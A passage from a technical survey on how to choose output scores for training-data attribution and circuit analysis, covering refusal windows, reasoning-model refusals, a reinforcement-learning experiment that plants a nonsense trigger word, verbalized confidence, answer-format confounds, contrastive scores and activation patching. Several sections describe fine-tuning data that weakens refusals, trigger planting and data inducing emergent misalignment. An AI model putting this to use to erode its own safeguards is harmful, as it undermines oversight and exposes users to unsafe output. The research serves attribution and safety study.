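| Alpaca, harmful and safe sets | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly, harmful set only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly, harmful and safe sets | 53.3% | 17.5% |

The ranking separated the examples that weakened refusals from those that mostly preserved them when it used both reference sets. With the harmful set alone, it failed on Alpaca and put the Dolly examples in the wrong order. Subtracting a second score, a general technique covered in the next section, made a large difference. The difference cannot come from the window, since every row uses ten tokens.

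There is much less evidence for the window itself. He and colleagues publish no comparison with a whole-response score, so "more informative" describes only what they found useful. Their appendix compares only windows of five and ten tokens, which gave 44.8% and 54.8% for the highest-ranked examples and 5.8% and 6.5% for the lowest-ranked. It reports no spread for these figures. In the main experiments with both reference sets, the standard deviation for the highest-ranked examples was 5.5 points on Alpaca and 17.4 on Dolly, so a ten-point difference could be partly noise.

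A whole-response comparison would also need care, because He and colleagues apply the ten-token window to the gradients of both reference responses and training examples, although the fine-tuning used the usual loss over every response token. The score therefore estimates the effect of training on only the opening of a long example, while the window already covers all of an answer as short as "8.". Replacing the window on both sides at once would not show which side had benefited from the change.

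Many of the highest-ranked examples were lists or mathematics. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen lists or mathematics, each weakened refusals more than a random mixture of examples did. The format was therefore a real cause, not just an artifact of the scoring window. An early-token score is well suited to detecting it, since an answer that starts with "1." has the same opening as step-by-step instructions for something harmful.

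An early-token score is less suited to explaining how helpful a response is when the model does not refuse. On Alpaca, after training on the highest-ranked examples, 95.8% of responses contained no refusal phrase, but the judge model classified only 66.5% as explicit help. Many responses therefore neither refused in the usual words nor fully complied, and their first ten tokens may look the same as those of responses that did fully comply.

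### When a fixed window fails

A fixed-length window can miss the refusal if the model starts with a polite preamble. Such preambles seem uncommon. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models refuse, found that 90% of refusals were explicit and only 3% used an explanation to delay the refusal. These are averages across models, so an analyst would still need to read a sample of refusals from the model under study.

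A model can also refuse partway through a response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to do this with texts that begin to comply with a harmful request and then switch to a refusal. When they supplied between 5 and 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model produced harmful content in 2.8% to 4.5% of cases, compared with 42.1% to 57.0% before the retraining. In such cases, the mask has to select the refusal phrase wherever it occurs. Scoring that phrase with the earlier text held fixed would help explain why the model stopped complying, but not why it began.

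Other replies fall between refusal and compliance. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) used judge models to label replies from nine commercial models as complied, partial, refused or asking for clarification, based on the content each reply provided. A partial answer may not open with a phrase that identifies it, so the analyst would have to find where the model withholds something.

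Reasoning models are a harder case because the outcome may be settled before the visible reply begins. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open models 1,946 prompts. They generated five reasoning traces per prompt and five replies per trace, then scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Scores varied much less among replies that followed the same trace than among all replies to the same prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation with the trace fixed was 0.003.

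An opening such as "I'm sorry" is therefore often a poor choice of scored tokens in these models, because it may be almost certain given the trace, as the closing 21 was in the arithmetic example.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for the point in the trace where the outcome was determined. They chose 32 prompts whose outcomes varied between traces, cut the traces off after successive sentences, and had the model finish each truncated trace ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to imitate the traces of a larger one, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For a request about identity theft, a trace that began with "someone is asking me" led to refusal in all 15 continuations. A trace that began with "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do it led to nearly full compliance, with an average score of 0.98.

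In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually over the trace. Scoring only the first sentence of the trace might therefore suit the distilled model on prompts like these, but not GPT-OSS-20B, for which the average over many traces described in the previous section would be a better target. The two models differ in size and training, so the experiment does not show why their patterns differ.

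The change that determines whether a model refuses may occur at positions where the output tokens are not useful to score. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a classifier trained to read a model's tendency to refuse from its internal activations. In reasoning models that did poorly on safety tests, the classifier's refusal score dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the visible reply. These tokens belong to the template that separates the reasoning from the reply. They are nearly the same whatever the model writes next, so their log-probabilities carry little information about refusal, even if the activations at those positions affect it.

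Some newer training methods also change the per-position pattern that Qi and colleagues measured. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before committing to a decision. The divergence between the model's aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a high divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts. An analyst can repeat the measurement on the model under study before choosing a window, if a version without the safety training is available.

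### A planted trigger word

A planted behaviour allows a stricter test of attribution, because the researcher knows which training outputs were rewarded for it. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used GRPO to plant a nonsense word in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and released the test setup as BehaviorTrace. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that generates several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the others.

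Nautiyal fine-tuned the model on ten examples that linked the word "frobnitz" in the prompt to "QZXBT" in the response, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, a randomly selected half of the responses could earn a bonus for containing QZXBT. An attribution method should find the responses that received the bonus.

Nautiyal had earlier removed such responses and retrained the model in a closely matched setup. This lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three random seeds. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

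The first analysis had one gradient for each training step, so it gave every response in a step the same score. Attribution initially seemed to work, because the methods found the rewarded responses at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking steps by gradient size, without any reference to QZXBT, found them at 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance rate and matched or beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds.

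This result follows from GRPO, in which a group contributes no gradient if all its responses earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so steps with rewarded responses tended to have larger gradients, whatever the word was. Among steps with non-zero gradients during the bonus period, every method performed at about chance. A method using one gradient per step could not have done much better, because most steps mixed rewarded and unrewarded responses.

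Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs did not contain the original texts, so this analysis used new responses from a model saved at step 100. The task was to rank responses that contained QZXBT above those in the same group that did not. The measure was AUC, the probability of ranking such a pair correctly, where 0.5 is chance.

Fluency was also a confound here. Between 82% and 93% of responses contained the word, so responses without it were unusual and tended to have a lower probability. On the third seed, ranking by average token log-probability gave an AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.669 for the better of two gradient-similarity scores. Nautiyal therefore removed the part of each score that fluency could predict linearly. The first two rows of the table show the AUCs after this adjustment, and the last two show cosines for the trigger tokens alone,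 where zero means no alignment.

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response, gradient direction (AUC) | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Whole response, gradient size only (AUC) | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Trigger tokens, target from real responses (cosine) | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| Trigger tokens, target at the start of a reply (cosine) | -0.027 | 0.002 | -0.111 |

The whole-response results were unstable. Gradient direction was above chance on two seeds and gradient size on a different two. Nautiyal had required in advance that direction beat both chance and gradient size, and it did not clearly do so on any seed. Generating new responses from the same seed-1 model lowered the AUC for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, so even the result for a single trained model was unreliable.

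The trigger-token gradients were more consistent. On all three seeds, they aligned with a target built from QZXBT where it occurred in real responses. They did not align with a target that placed the same word at the start of a reply, and on seed 2 the two pointed in somewhat opposite directions. The target therefore needed realistic preceding text as well as the right word.

The output layer shows how context can matter this much. The logit of token $v$ is $w_v \cdot h$, where $w_v$ is the token's row in the output matrix and $h$ is the model's internal state at that position. The gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to its own row is

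$$\nabla_{w_v} \log p_v = (1 - p_v)\, h$$

For this part of the gradient, two occurrences of the same word align only as well as the internal states that precede them. Those states can differ greatly between the start of a reply and the middle of a sentence.

Dilution could explain why a whole-response gradient loses the signal. If a response has 100 tokens whose gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their sum is ten times as long as the trigger token's gradient. A cosine of 0.230 for the trigger token would fall to 0.023 for the whole response. The factor $1-p$ would reduce the cosine further if the model already predicted the trigger confidently.

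However, Nautiyal's experiment does not isolate this effect. The whole-response test used a different target, the gradient of a sentence containing the trigger minus the gradient of the same sentence with a neutral word. It also measured whether a score could rank responses, while the trigger-token test measured only whether two gradients pointed the same way. Token-level scoring would have to rank the rewarded responses above unrewarded ones that also contain QZXBT to show that it finds the responsible outputs. Nautiyal describes the result as a lead, not a validated method.

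The evidence is also limited to one small model, one planted word and one reinforcement learning method, and the separate gradients for each response come from a single training step. The model uses the same embedding for the trigger in its input and output, which may help its gradients align. Finding a nonsense word also doesn't require gradients, and Nautiyal notes that searching for the word and checking the reward nearly recovers the right answer. It is unknown whether the same approach would work for a behaviour with no fixed wording, such as flattery.

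Attribution can also miss a trigger when part of the gradient is discarded. Early in the project, Nautiyal made this error by keeping only the first 65,536 parameters of each gradient to save space. These covered the embeddings of about 43 tokens, none of them in the trigger. The final version compressed the whole gradient instead. Even a well-chosen mask is of little use if the calculation omits the parameters most closely tied to the scored tokens.

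### Stated confidence

In the last case, the behaviour's position in the output is easy to find. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked whether a model's stated confidence comes from training documents about the question or from documents that merely contain the language of confidence. In their method, TracVC, the model answers a question and is then prompted for the probability that its answer is correct, which it gives as a number between 0 and 1.

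For each question, TracVC uses word matching to retrieve ten training documents similar to the question and answer (content documents) and ten similar to the request for a probability and the model's reply (confidence documents). It scores each document by the cosine between its loss gradient and the gradient for the conversation. The researchers then compare every content document with every confidence document. They divide the number of pairs in which the content document scores higher by the number in which the confidence document does, so a ratio below 1 means that confidence documents score higher more often.

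The loss on the conversation covers the question, the answer, the request and the stated confidence. As a check, Xia and colleagues repeated the analysis without the stated confidence. The table combines five question-answering datasets and documents from both pretraining and later training.

| Model | Ratio with the stated confidence | Ratio without it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 0.75 |
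| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 1.17 |

For OLMo2-13B, content documents won about 44% of the comparisons with the confidence tokens and 43% without them. Xia and colleagues read the small differences as evidence that the method is robust to variations in a model's stated confidence. They conclude that OLMo2-13B may imitate expressions of certainty instead of basing its confidence on relevant content.

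The same numbers support a less favourable reading, that the score depends little on the confidence tokens. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the answer, $u$ the request for a probability and $c$ the stated confidence. Only the term $\mathcal{L}(c \mid q, a, u)$ in the summed loss concerns the stated confidence. A number such as 0.9 is a few tokens long, while the request alone is about twenty words. The model also gave its most likely reply, so the factor $1-p$ may make this term smaller still. The check removes the term entirely and the ratio hardly changes, although a measure of where stated confidence comes from should change when that confidence is removed.

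The model did not write most of the remaining text. This loss gives documents a higher score for making the user's words more likely, as does the combined prompt and response that Anders and colleagues used. TracVC retrieved the confidence documents because they share words with the request for a probability, so they might score well by making that request more predictable, whatever number the model gives in reply.

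TracVC's choice of parameters strengthens this concern, because it uses only the gradient with respect to the input embeddings. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, the input embedding of a token that does not appear in a text has zero gradient, so only tokens shared by a document and a conversation contribute to their dot product. Xia and colleagues correctly point out that these gradients also pass through the higher layers, so the score is more than a word count. But it still depends on shared vocabulary, and TracVC also chose the documents by word matching.

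Another of the paper's findings has a similar alternative explanation. For OLMo2-13B, content documents did better on questions the model answered correctly. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model bases its confidence more on relevant content when it has seen that content in training. But the scored text also includes the answer, so a document containing the correct answer could make the answer tokens more likely without affecting the stated confidence.

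The confidence tokens may still matter even though the differences are small. If the same documents influence both the conversation and the stated confidence, removing the confidence would change little. The ratio could also stay nearly the same if some comparisons switched to the content document while others switched away from it. The ratio changed more for OLMo2-13B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, falling from 0.77 to 0.70.

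A direct test would keep the conversation as context but score only the tokens of the stated confidence, using $\log p_\theta(c \mid q, a, u)$. Subtracting one published score from the other cannot recover this quantity, because each cosine has a different divisor. The researchers could also change the model's number, for example from 0.9 to 0.3, and see whether the ranking changes. If the ranking stayed the same, the top documents would explain at most why the model gives a number when asked, not why the number is high.

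## Answer format and contrastive scores

A token that gives an answer also shows how the answer is written. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice science question with the letter B. It has to reply with a bare letter, and it has to prefer B to the other letters. The log-probability splits in the same way:

$$\log p(\text{B}) = \log p(\text{a letter}) + \log p(\text{B} \mid \text{a letter})$$

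If a model answers a science question with a letter 60% of the time, and that letter is B 70% of the time, the probability of B is 0.42. A history quiz with lettered answers might raise the probability of answering with a letter from 0.6 to 0.8, which adds 0.29 to the log-probability of B. A science text that raises the probability of choosing B among the letters from 0.7 to 0.8 adds only 0.13. An answer-only score would therefore rank the quiz first, although it contains no science. Narrowing the mask cannot separate the two effects, because the same token carries both the format and the content.

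### Separating format from task

The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary benchmarks because tests of knowledge are often multiple choice. Kim and colleagues separated them by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The benchmarks cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. Two of the formats are True/False and Yes/No, and four offer options labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4. The seventh is JSON, a structured notation that software can read, in which the model writes out the answer between quotation marks. This gave 35 datasets, and the researchers used 64 examples from each.

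The loss covered only the answer tokens. Kim and colleagues left the embedding and output matrices out of the gradients, so that two datasets could not match merely by using the same answer words. For each pair of datasets $A$ and $B$, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of examples, giving $\hat{c}(A,B)$. Noise in individual gradients pulls this average towards zero, so they corrected for it:

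$$\tilde{c}(A,B) = \frac{\hat{c}(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

Here $c_A$ is the average cosine between different examples within $A$. If the averages within two datasets are 0.25 and 0.16, and the average between them is 0.08, the corrected cosine is $0.08 / \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.16} = 0.4$. This value compares the directions shared by the examples in each dataset, and individual examples align less well.

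Across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the corrected cosine was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same kind of format and near 0 for the same benchmark in different kinds of format. Pairs of datasets with neither in common averaged -0.001 and never exceeded 0.03, so sharing a task made almost no difference. The ordering was the same in early pretraining checkpoints and in fine-tuned models. Formats with different labels, such as A–D and 1–4, also aligned, so the gradients reflect the structure of the answer and not only its symbols.

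This is strong evidence about tasks but weaker evidence about individual facts. Each average covers 4,096 pairs of examples, of which at most 64 match a question with its own rewritten version, so a signal specific to one question would barely affect the average. Six of the seven formats also reduce the answer to one of two words or four labels, so the scored tokens contain little of the answer's content. Only JSON spells the answer out, so the experiment does not test whether two written-out versions of an answer, such as JSON and a plain sentence, would align.

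### What LESS selects

The result is directly relevant to *LESS*, which uses gradient similarity to choose fine-tuning data for a target benchmark. It first fine-tunes a model on a random 5% of the available data. It then scores each candidate against a few example answers from the target, using a version of TracIn with four checkpoints and cosines instead of dot products, and selects the top 5%. On three benchmarks, Llama-2-7B scored 2.6 to 3.7 points higher when trained on this selection than when trained on a random 5%. On one of the three, the selection also beat the full dataset.

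*LESS* says that its method "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples of the reasoning skills the target needs. The evidence is a comparison of the examples ranked highly for a Bengali question about a passage, taken from the multilingual benchmark TydiQA. Two other methods returned Bengali text from unrelated tasks, one of them hate-speech detection, while the *LESS* method returned an English question about a passage. The score was therefore not just matching languages, but it could have been matching answer format, since questions about a passage usually have short answers taken from that passage.

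Kim and colleagues examined the released *LESS* selections. The pool contained about 270,000 examples, none of them from the three target benchmarks. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Over-selection | Approximate share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Reasoning, then an answer | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
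| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

Each selection favoured the target's own format, but lettered answers still made up only about 3% of the MMLU selection because the pool had so few. The share of long answers changed more, from 68% of the pool to roughly 14% of the MMLU selection. These figures depend on how the researchers labelled formats. If every example from the pool's reasoning dataset counts as reasoning, the over-selection for BBH falls to 1.7 times. The researchers also only examined a finished selection, so they can't rule out that examples in the right format had more relevant content too.

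Kim and colleagues accept that training on examples in the target's format often raises benchmark scores. A model that knows the answer but replies with a paragraph will lose marks on a test that expects a letter. They dispute the interpretation of the scores, not the measured gains. A preference for the right format may be useful to someone choosing training data, but it misleads someone who wants to know where the model learned the science.

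In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) divided candidates into ten groups by their distance from the target examples and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each. When they measured distance with *LESS* gradients, closer groups consistently gave a lower loss on the target responses, which is the quantity *LESS* is built to predict. This was not true of two methods based on text representations. But on four of five benchmarks, the model trained on the closest group according to a sentence encoder scored higher than the model trained on the closest group according to *LESS*, even though the sentence encoder's group gave a much higher loss. The loss counts every response token, including those that only set the format, so it can fall without the model answering more questions correctly.

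The wording of the prompt also matters, even though the mask gives it zero weight. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) reworded the instructions in target examples from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, without changing the content or answers. They ran *LESS* on five versions and measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two. The average overlap was 22.6% for Llama-2-7B and 18.5% for Qwen3-4B. At 22.6%, two selections of equal size share only about 37% of their examples.

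The proposed remedy uses gradients from a single layer, chosen because its gradients are large but change little when the wording changes, and combines the resulting ranking with one based on text similarity. This raised the overlap on HellaSwag to 49.3% and 36.6%. Most of the improvement in consistency came from the choice of layer. On TydiQA with Qwen3-4B, however, the overlap fell from 62.8% to 50.0%.

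### Subtracting an alternative

A contrastive score deals with format in the target function itself. The analyst chooses an alternative output $y'$ and subtracts its score from that of the output being explained:

$$f(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

In the multiple-choice example, subtracting the log-probability of C from that of B removes the term for replying with a letter, because both include it. The history quiz then scores zero unless it also makes the model prefer B to C. The influence formula stays the same, and a document's score becomes its influence on $y$ minus its influence on $y'$.

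This also works for longer texts, such as the sentences "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Suppose the training data includes a furniture catalogue and a page of sentences with plural subjects. The table gives invented values for their influence on the log-probability of each part.

| Part of the sentence | Catalogue, "are" | Catalogue, "is" | Plural page, "are" | Plural page, "is" |
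|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| are / is | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | -0.05 |
| on the table | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole sentence | **0.19** | 0.18 | 0.04 | -0.05 |

Scoring only the correct sentence ranks the catalogue first, by 0.19 to 0.04. The contrastive score ranks the plural page first, by 0.09 to 0.01. In the contrastive score, the first five words cancel exactly because the model reads the same text up to that point in both sentences. The last three words follow different verbs, so they cancel only approximately. Normalising each sentence's gradient before subtracting, as Sindlinger and colleagues do, removes even the exact cancellation.

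Contrast also changes how the model's confidence affects the score. When two tokens compete for the same position, the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, a common measure in research on model components. The gradient of this difference with respect to the logits is +1 for one token and -1 for the other, whatever their probabilities. The factor $1-p$ therefore disappears from the query side, as it does with log-odds, although a contrastive score compares a token with only one competitor rather than all of them together.

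### Tracing errors in summaries

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) used contrast to clean training data. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, they looked for training examples that made a summarisation model produce claims that were not in the source text. For each training example, they scored the whole faulty summary and subtracted the score of a human-corrected version. A high result means that the training example favours the error over the correction.

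To estimate the score, they made two copies of the model and trained one for a few steps on the corrected summaries and the other on the faulty ones. They then compared each training example's loss under the two copies. If the loss was higher under the corrected copy, the example probably supported the error. They trained a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and used it to rank the whole dataset.

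To test the method against known causes, Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in a set of news summaries, for instance by replacing "England" with "China" where the article was about England. They gave the method five of the resulting mistakes with corrections. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every planted example ranks above all the others. The full method scored between 0.90 and 0.96 on four such substitutions, while BM25 scored at most 0.32 and TracIn at most 0.06.

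They also tested the method with parts removed, on the substitution of "Belfast" for "London". Removing the classifier lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.86, and removing the contrast as well lowered it to 0.18. The second drop directly measures what the contrast adds, though the task suits it unusually well because each correction changed only one name in the summary.

On real data, Ladhak and colleagues removed the examples their method identified and retrained the model. In summaries of New York Times articles, removing 50,000 examples lowered the share that named a person not in the article from 18.1% to 5.2%. The best alternative method lowered it to 14.3%. On a dataset of restaurant descriptions, their method lowered the rate of factual errors from 6.1% to 2.8%, while TracIn lowered it to 5.1%. These results are for the whole method, so they do not show how much of the improvement came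 from the contrast.

The correction has to be close to the faulty output. An article can have many good summaries, so Ladhak and colleagues edited the faulty summary to get the closest correct one. Subtracting the score of an independently written summary would have mixed differences in length, wording and emphasis into the contrastive score.

### Tracing grammatical preferences

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, published in October 2026, applied contrast to grammar. Its sentence pairs come from the benchmark BLiMP. In one pair, patients "didn't investigate themselves" or, wrongly, "itself". The score $s(x)$ of a sentence is the sum of its token log-probabilities from the second word to the end-of-sentence marker, without dividing by length. The target function is a loss on the margin $m$ between the grammatical sentence $x^+$ and the ungrammatical one $x^-$:

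$$m = s(x^+) - s(x^-), \qquad \ell = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \nabla_\theta \ell = -\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model would pick the wrong sentence if it had to choose one of the two. It is 0.05 when the margin is 3 and 0.95 when the margin is -3, so a pair that the model gets wrong counts about 20 times as much as one it gets right by the same margin. This weight is again a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is now the probability of picking the right sentence of the pair. Here the researchers used it deliberately, to target weak preferences.

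They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and ranked the sentences by influence for 15 grammatical phenomena. They set aside sentences that directly contained the phenomenon, then retrained the models without the 60,000 most influential of the rest. For every phenomenon and every model, accuracy on unseen pairs fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

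The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing the sentences selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those selected for another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3. A score dominated by general fluency would not have produced this difference. One influential sentence for the pair about patients, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has a different topic but the same agreement between a plural subject and "themselves".

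The study did not include an uncontrasted score for comparison, so it validates the rankings without measuring what subtraction contributed. Exact cancellation was also limited in pairs such as "Should I ever join?" and "I should ever join", where the word order differs from the start and most of the shared words therefore follow different text. Because BLiMP builds its pairs from templates, the query pairs and the test pairs have the same sentence frames. The largest drops generally occurred where the models were already weak. The paper acknowledges that removal in those cases may have shifted preferences about the templates rather than about grammar in general, which would be another effect of form.

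### Removing what all candidates share

Contrastive scores require an alternative for every query. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) instead subtract what the candidate training examples have in common. In the long reasoning traces they studied, 50 directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variation among candidate gradients. Before comparing the candidates with the target examples, their method subtracts the average candidate gradient and removes the leading directions from both.

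As a check, they tested how often they could tell from a ranking which of five mathematics benchmarks it was made for (chance was 20%). They could identify the benchmark 56% of the time from rankings based only on the 50 shared directions, and 71% of the time from rankings made after removing those directions and the average. Models trained on 10,000 examples chosen by the full method averaged 60.7% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.0% for *LESS*. But the full method also filters candidates by topic and takes gradient size into account.

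The shared directions may represent the layout of a reasoning trace, but they may also represent reasoning skills that all five benchmarks need. Removing the directions discards both, which is acceptable for telling one mathematics benchmark from another but not for finding out where a model learned to reason at all.

### Scoring an internal direction

A more radical way to avoid matching the wording is to stop scoring output tokens. *Concept Influence*, from February 2026, scores how strongly a concept is active inside the model while it processes a response:

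$$f_v(\theta) = v \cdot a_\ell(x;\theta)$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the model's activation at layer $\ell$, and $v$ is a direction in activation space that represents a concept such as evil. The gradient of $f_v$ replaces the gradient of the token score, and the rest of the influence formula is unchanged.

In the main experiment, on emergent misalignment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half the examples in each were harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. The researchers ranked the examples by their influence on the evil direction, removed either the highest or the lowest, and trained again. Another model judged how evil the answers were. On all four datasets, removing examples this way changed the model's behaviour more effectively than removing them by their influence on the loss of the responses.

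According to FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence*, training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small subset selected by influence gave about 10. The paper's method also seemed less sensitive to incidental words. One response recommended violent revenge but mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while the evil direction linked it to examples about conspiracy theories and criminality.

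On OASST1, a real set of assistant conversations, Concept Influence had a smaller advantage over ordinary influence functions. It did slightly worse, though within the margin of error, when the researchers kept only a very small share of the data, and better when they kept more than 10%. A method that needs much less compute gave the best result. It measures each training example's activation along the direction and computes no gradients. With 5% of the data, it matched the full dataset's score for following instructions and had an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. On the mathematical mistakes, however, this method sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

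The analyst no longer chooses which tokens to score, but must choose a direction, a layer and the responses on which to measure the activation. The researchers used layer 20 for Qwen and layer 16 for Llama, and measured activations on the fine-tuned model's responses that the judge had rated most evil. Token positions still matter because the model has a separate activation at each one. The direction may depend on a contrast, because researchers often compute such directions by taking the average activation on text with a trait and subtracting the average on text without it. If the evil examples were also blunter, the direction would partly represent bluntness. The paper's baseline was the loss on whole responses, so it is unknown whether an internal direction does better than subtracting a well-matched alternative.

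### How the alternative changes the question

Every contrastive score answers a question of the form "why this and not that?", and the alternative supplies the "that". Suppose a model answers (7 - 4) * 7 with 21 and shows no working. Different alternatives would then lead to different documents:

| Alternative subtracted from 21 | What a high-scoring document helps to explain |
|---|---|
| -21 | Why the model respected the brackets |
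| 24 | Why it multiplied 3 by 7 correctly |
| twenty-one | Why it wrote digits |
| I'm not sure | Why it gave an answer at all |

The harmful and safe reference sets in He et al. involve the same choice, because the wording of the refusals determines what the subtraction removes.

When the model is confident in its answer, almost all of the contrastive gradient comes from the alternative. If 21 has a probability of 0.99, for example, the gradient of its log-probability is close to zero. An implausible alternative can then produce high scores with no practical meaning. If 24 has a probability of 0.001 and a document lowers its log-probability by 0.30, the document gets a contrastive score of about 0.30, even though it reduces the probability of 24 by less than 0.0003 and barely changes the probability of 21.

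Subtraction can also hide a real cause. A textbook that teaches the model to answer arithmetic questions with a number raises the probability of both 21 and 24, so its contrastive score is near zero, even though the model might not have given a number without it. To find out where the model learned to answer with a number, an analyst would also need the uncontrasted score, or a contrast with an answer such as "I'm not sure".

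When the two outputs differ in length, the longer one also adds tokens to the score that have no counterparts in the shorter one to cancel them. "I'm not sure" is several tokens long, so part of its score reflects how the model phrases doubt. The analyst can reduce this effect by contrasting only the first token at which the two outputs differ, or by summing the probabilities of several expressions of doubt, as with the set of refusal openings in the previous section. If the top documents change when the analyst swaps one reasonable alternative for another, the ranking depends on that particular comparison and does not explain the answer in general.

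## Which model components appear responsible

Researchers who study a model's internal components also have to choose an output score, often one that contrasts two possible next tokens. Unlike researchers who trace training data, they can alter a component and run the model again without retraining it. The components are usually attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron layers, which process each position separately. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour.

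### How activation patching works

A standard test prompt, used for example in *IBCircuit* (2026), is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be Mary, the indirect object. On prompts like this, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that the right name's logit was about 3.5 higher than the repeated name's on average, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely. Activation patching looks for the components behind this preference in four steps:

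1. Run the model on the prompt above (the clean prompt) and save each component's activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to", where the answer should be John.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the clean prompt.
4. Measure how far the output score moves back towards its clean value.

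The analyst repeats the last two steps for every component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

LD is the logit difference, here the logit of Mary minus the logit of John. If LD is 3.5 on the clean prompt, -3.5 on the corrupted prompt and -2.1 after patching one head, that head has an effect of 1.4 / 7 = 0.2.

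Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original is necessary for the behaviour. If either of two heads can supply the name, restoring one of them is enough to restore the behaviour, but disrupting one changes little. Some models also have backup heads that become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these backups make up for about 70% of the lost effect.

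### What each output score counts

Suppose the logits on the clean prompt are 5 for Mary, 2 for John and 0 for Alice, a name that is not in the prompt. All other tokens together contribute as much to the softmax as one token with a logit of 4, so Mary has a probability of 0.70. The table shows the effect of removing each of four hypothetical components. The last column is the KL divergence between the full next-token distributions before and after the removal.

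| What the component does | Fall in log-probability of Mary | Fall in logit difference, Mary minus John | Fall in logit difference, Mary minus Alice | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all three names by 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Raises the two names in the prompt by 1 | 0.37 | 0 | **1** | 0.11 |
| Lowers the repeated name, John, by 1 | 0.06 | **1** | 0 | 0.02 |
| Raises Mary by 1 | **0.41** | **1** | **1** | **0.12** |

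Under log-probability, the component that raises every name scores almost as high as the one that picks out Mary, but it scores zero under either logit difference. The component that lowers John scores lowest under log-probability because John had a probability of only 0.03, so lowering it further barely raises Mary's. That component ties for the highest score when Mary is compared with John and scores zero when Mary is compared with Alice. The comparison with John is useful for studying how the model tells the two people in the sentence apart, and the comparison with Alice for studying why it chooses a name from the sentence at all.

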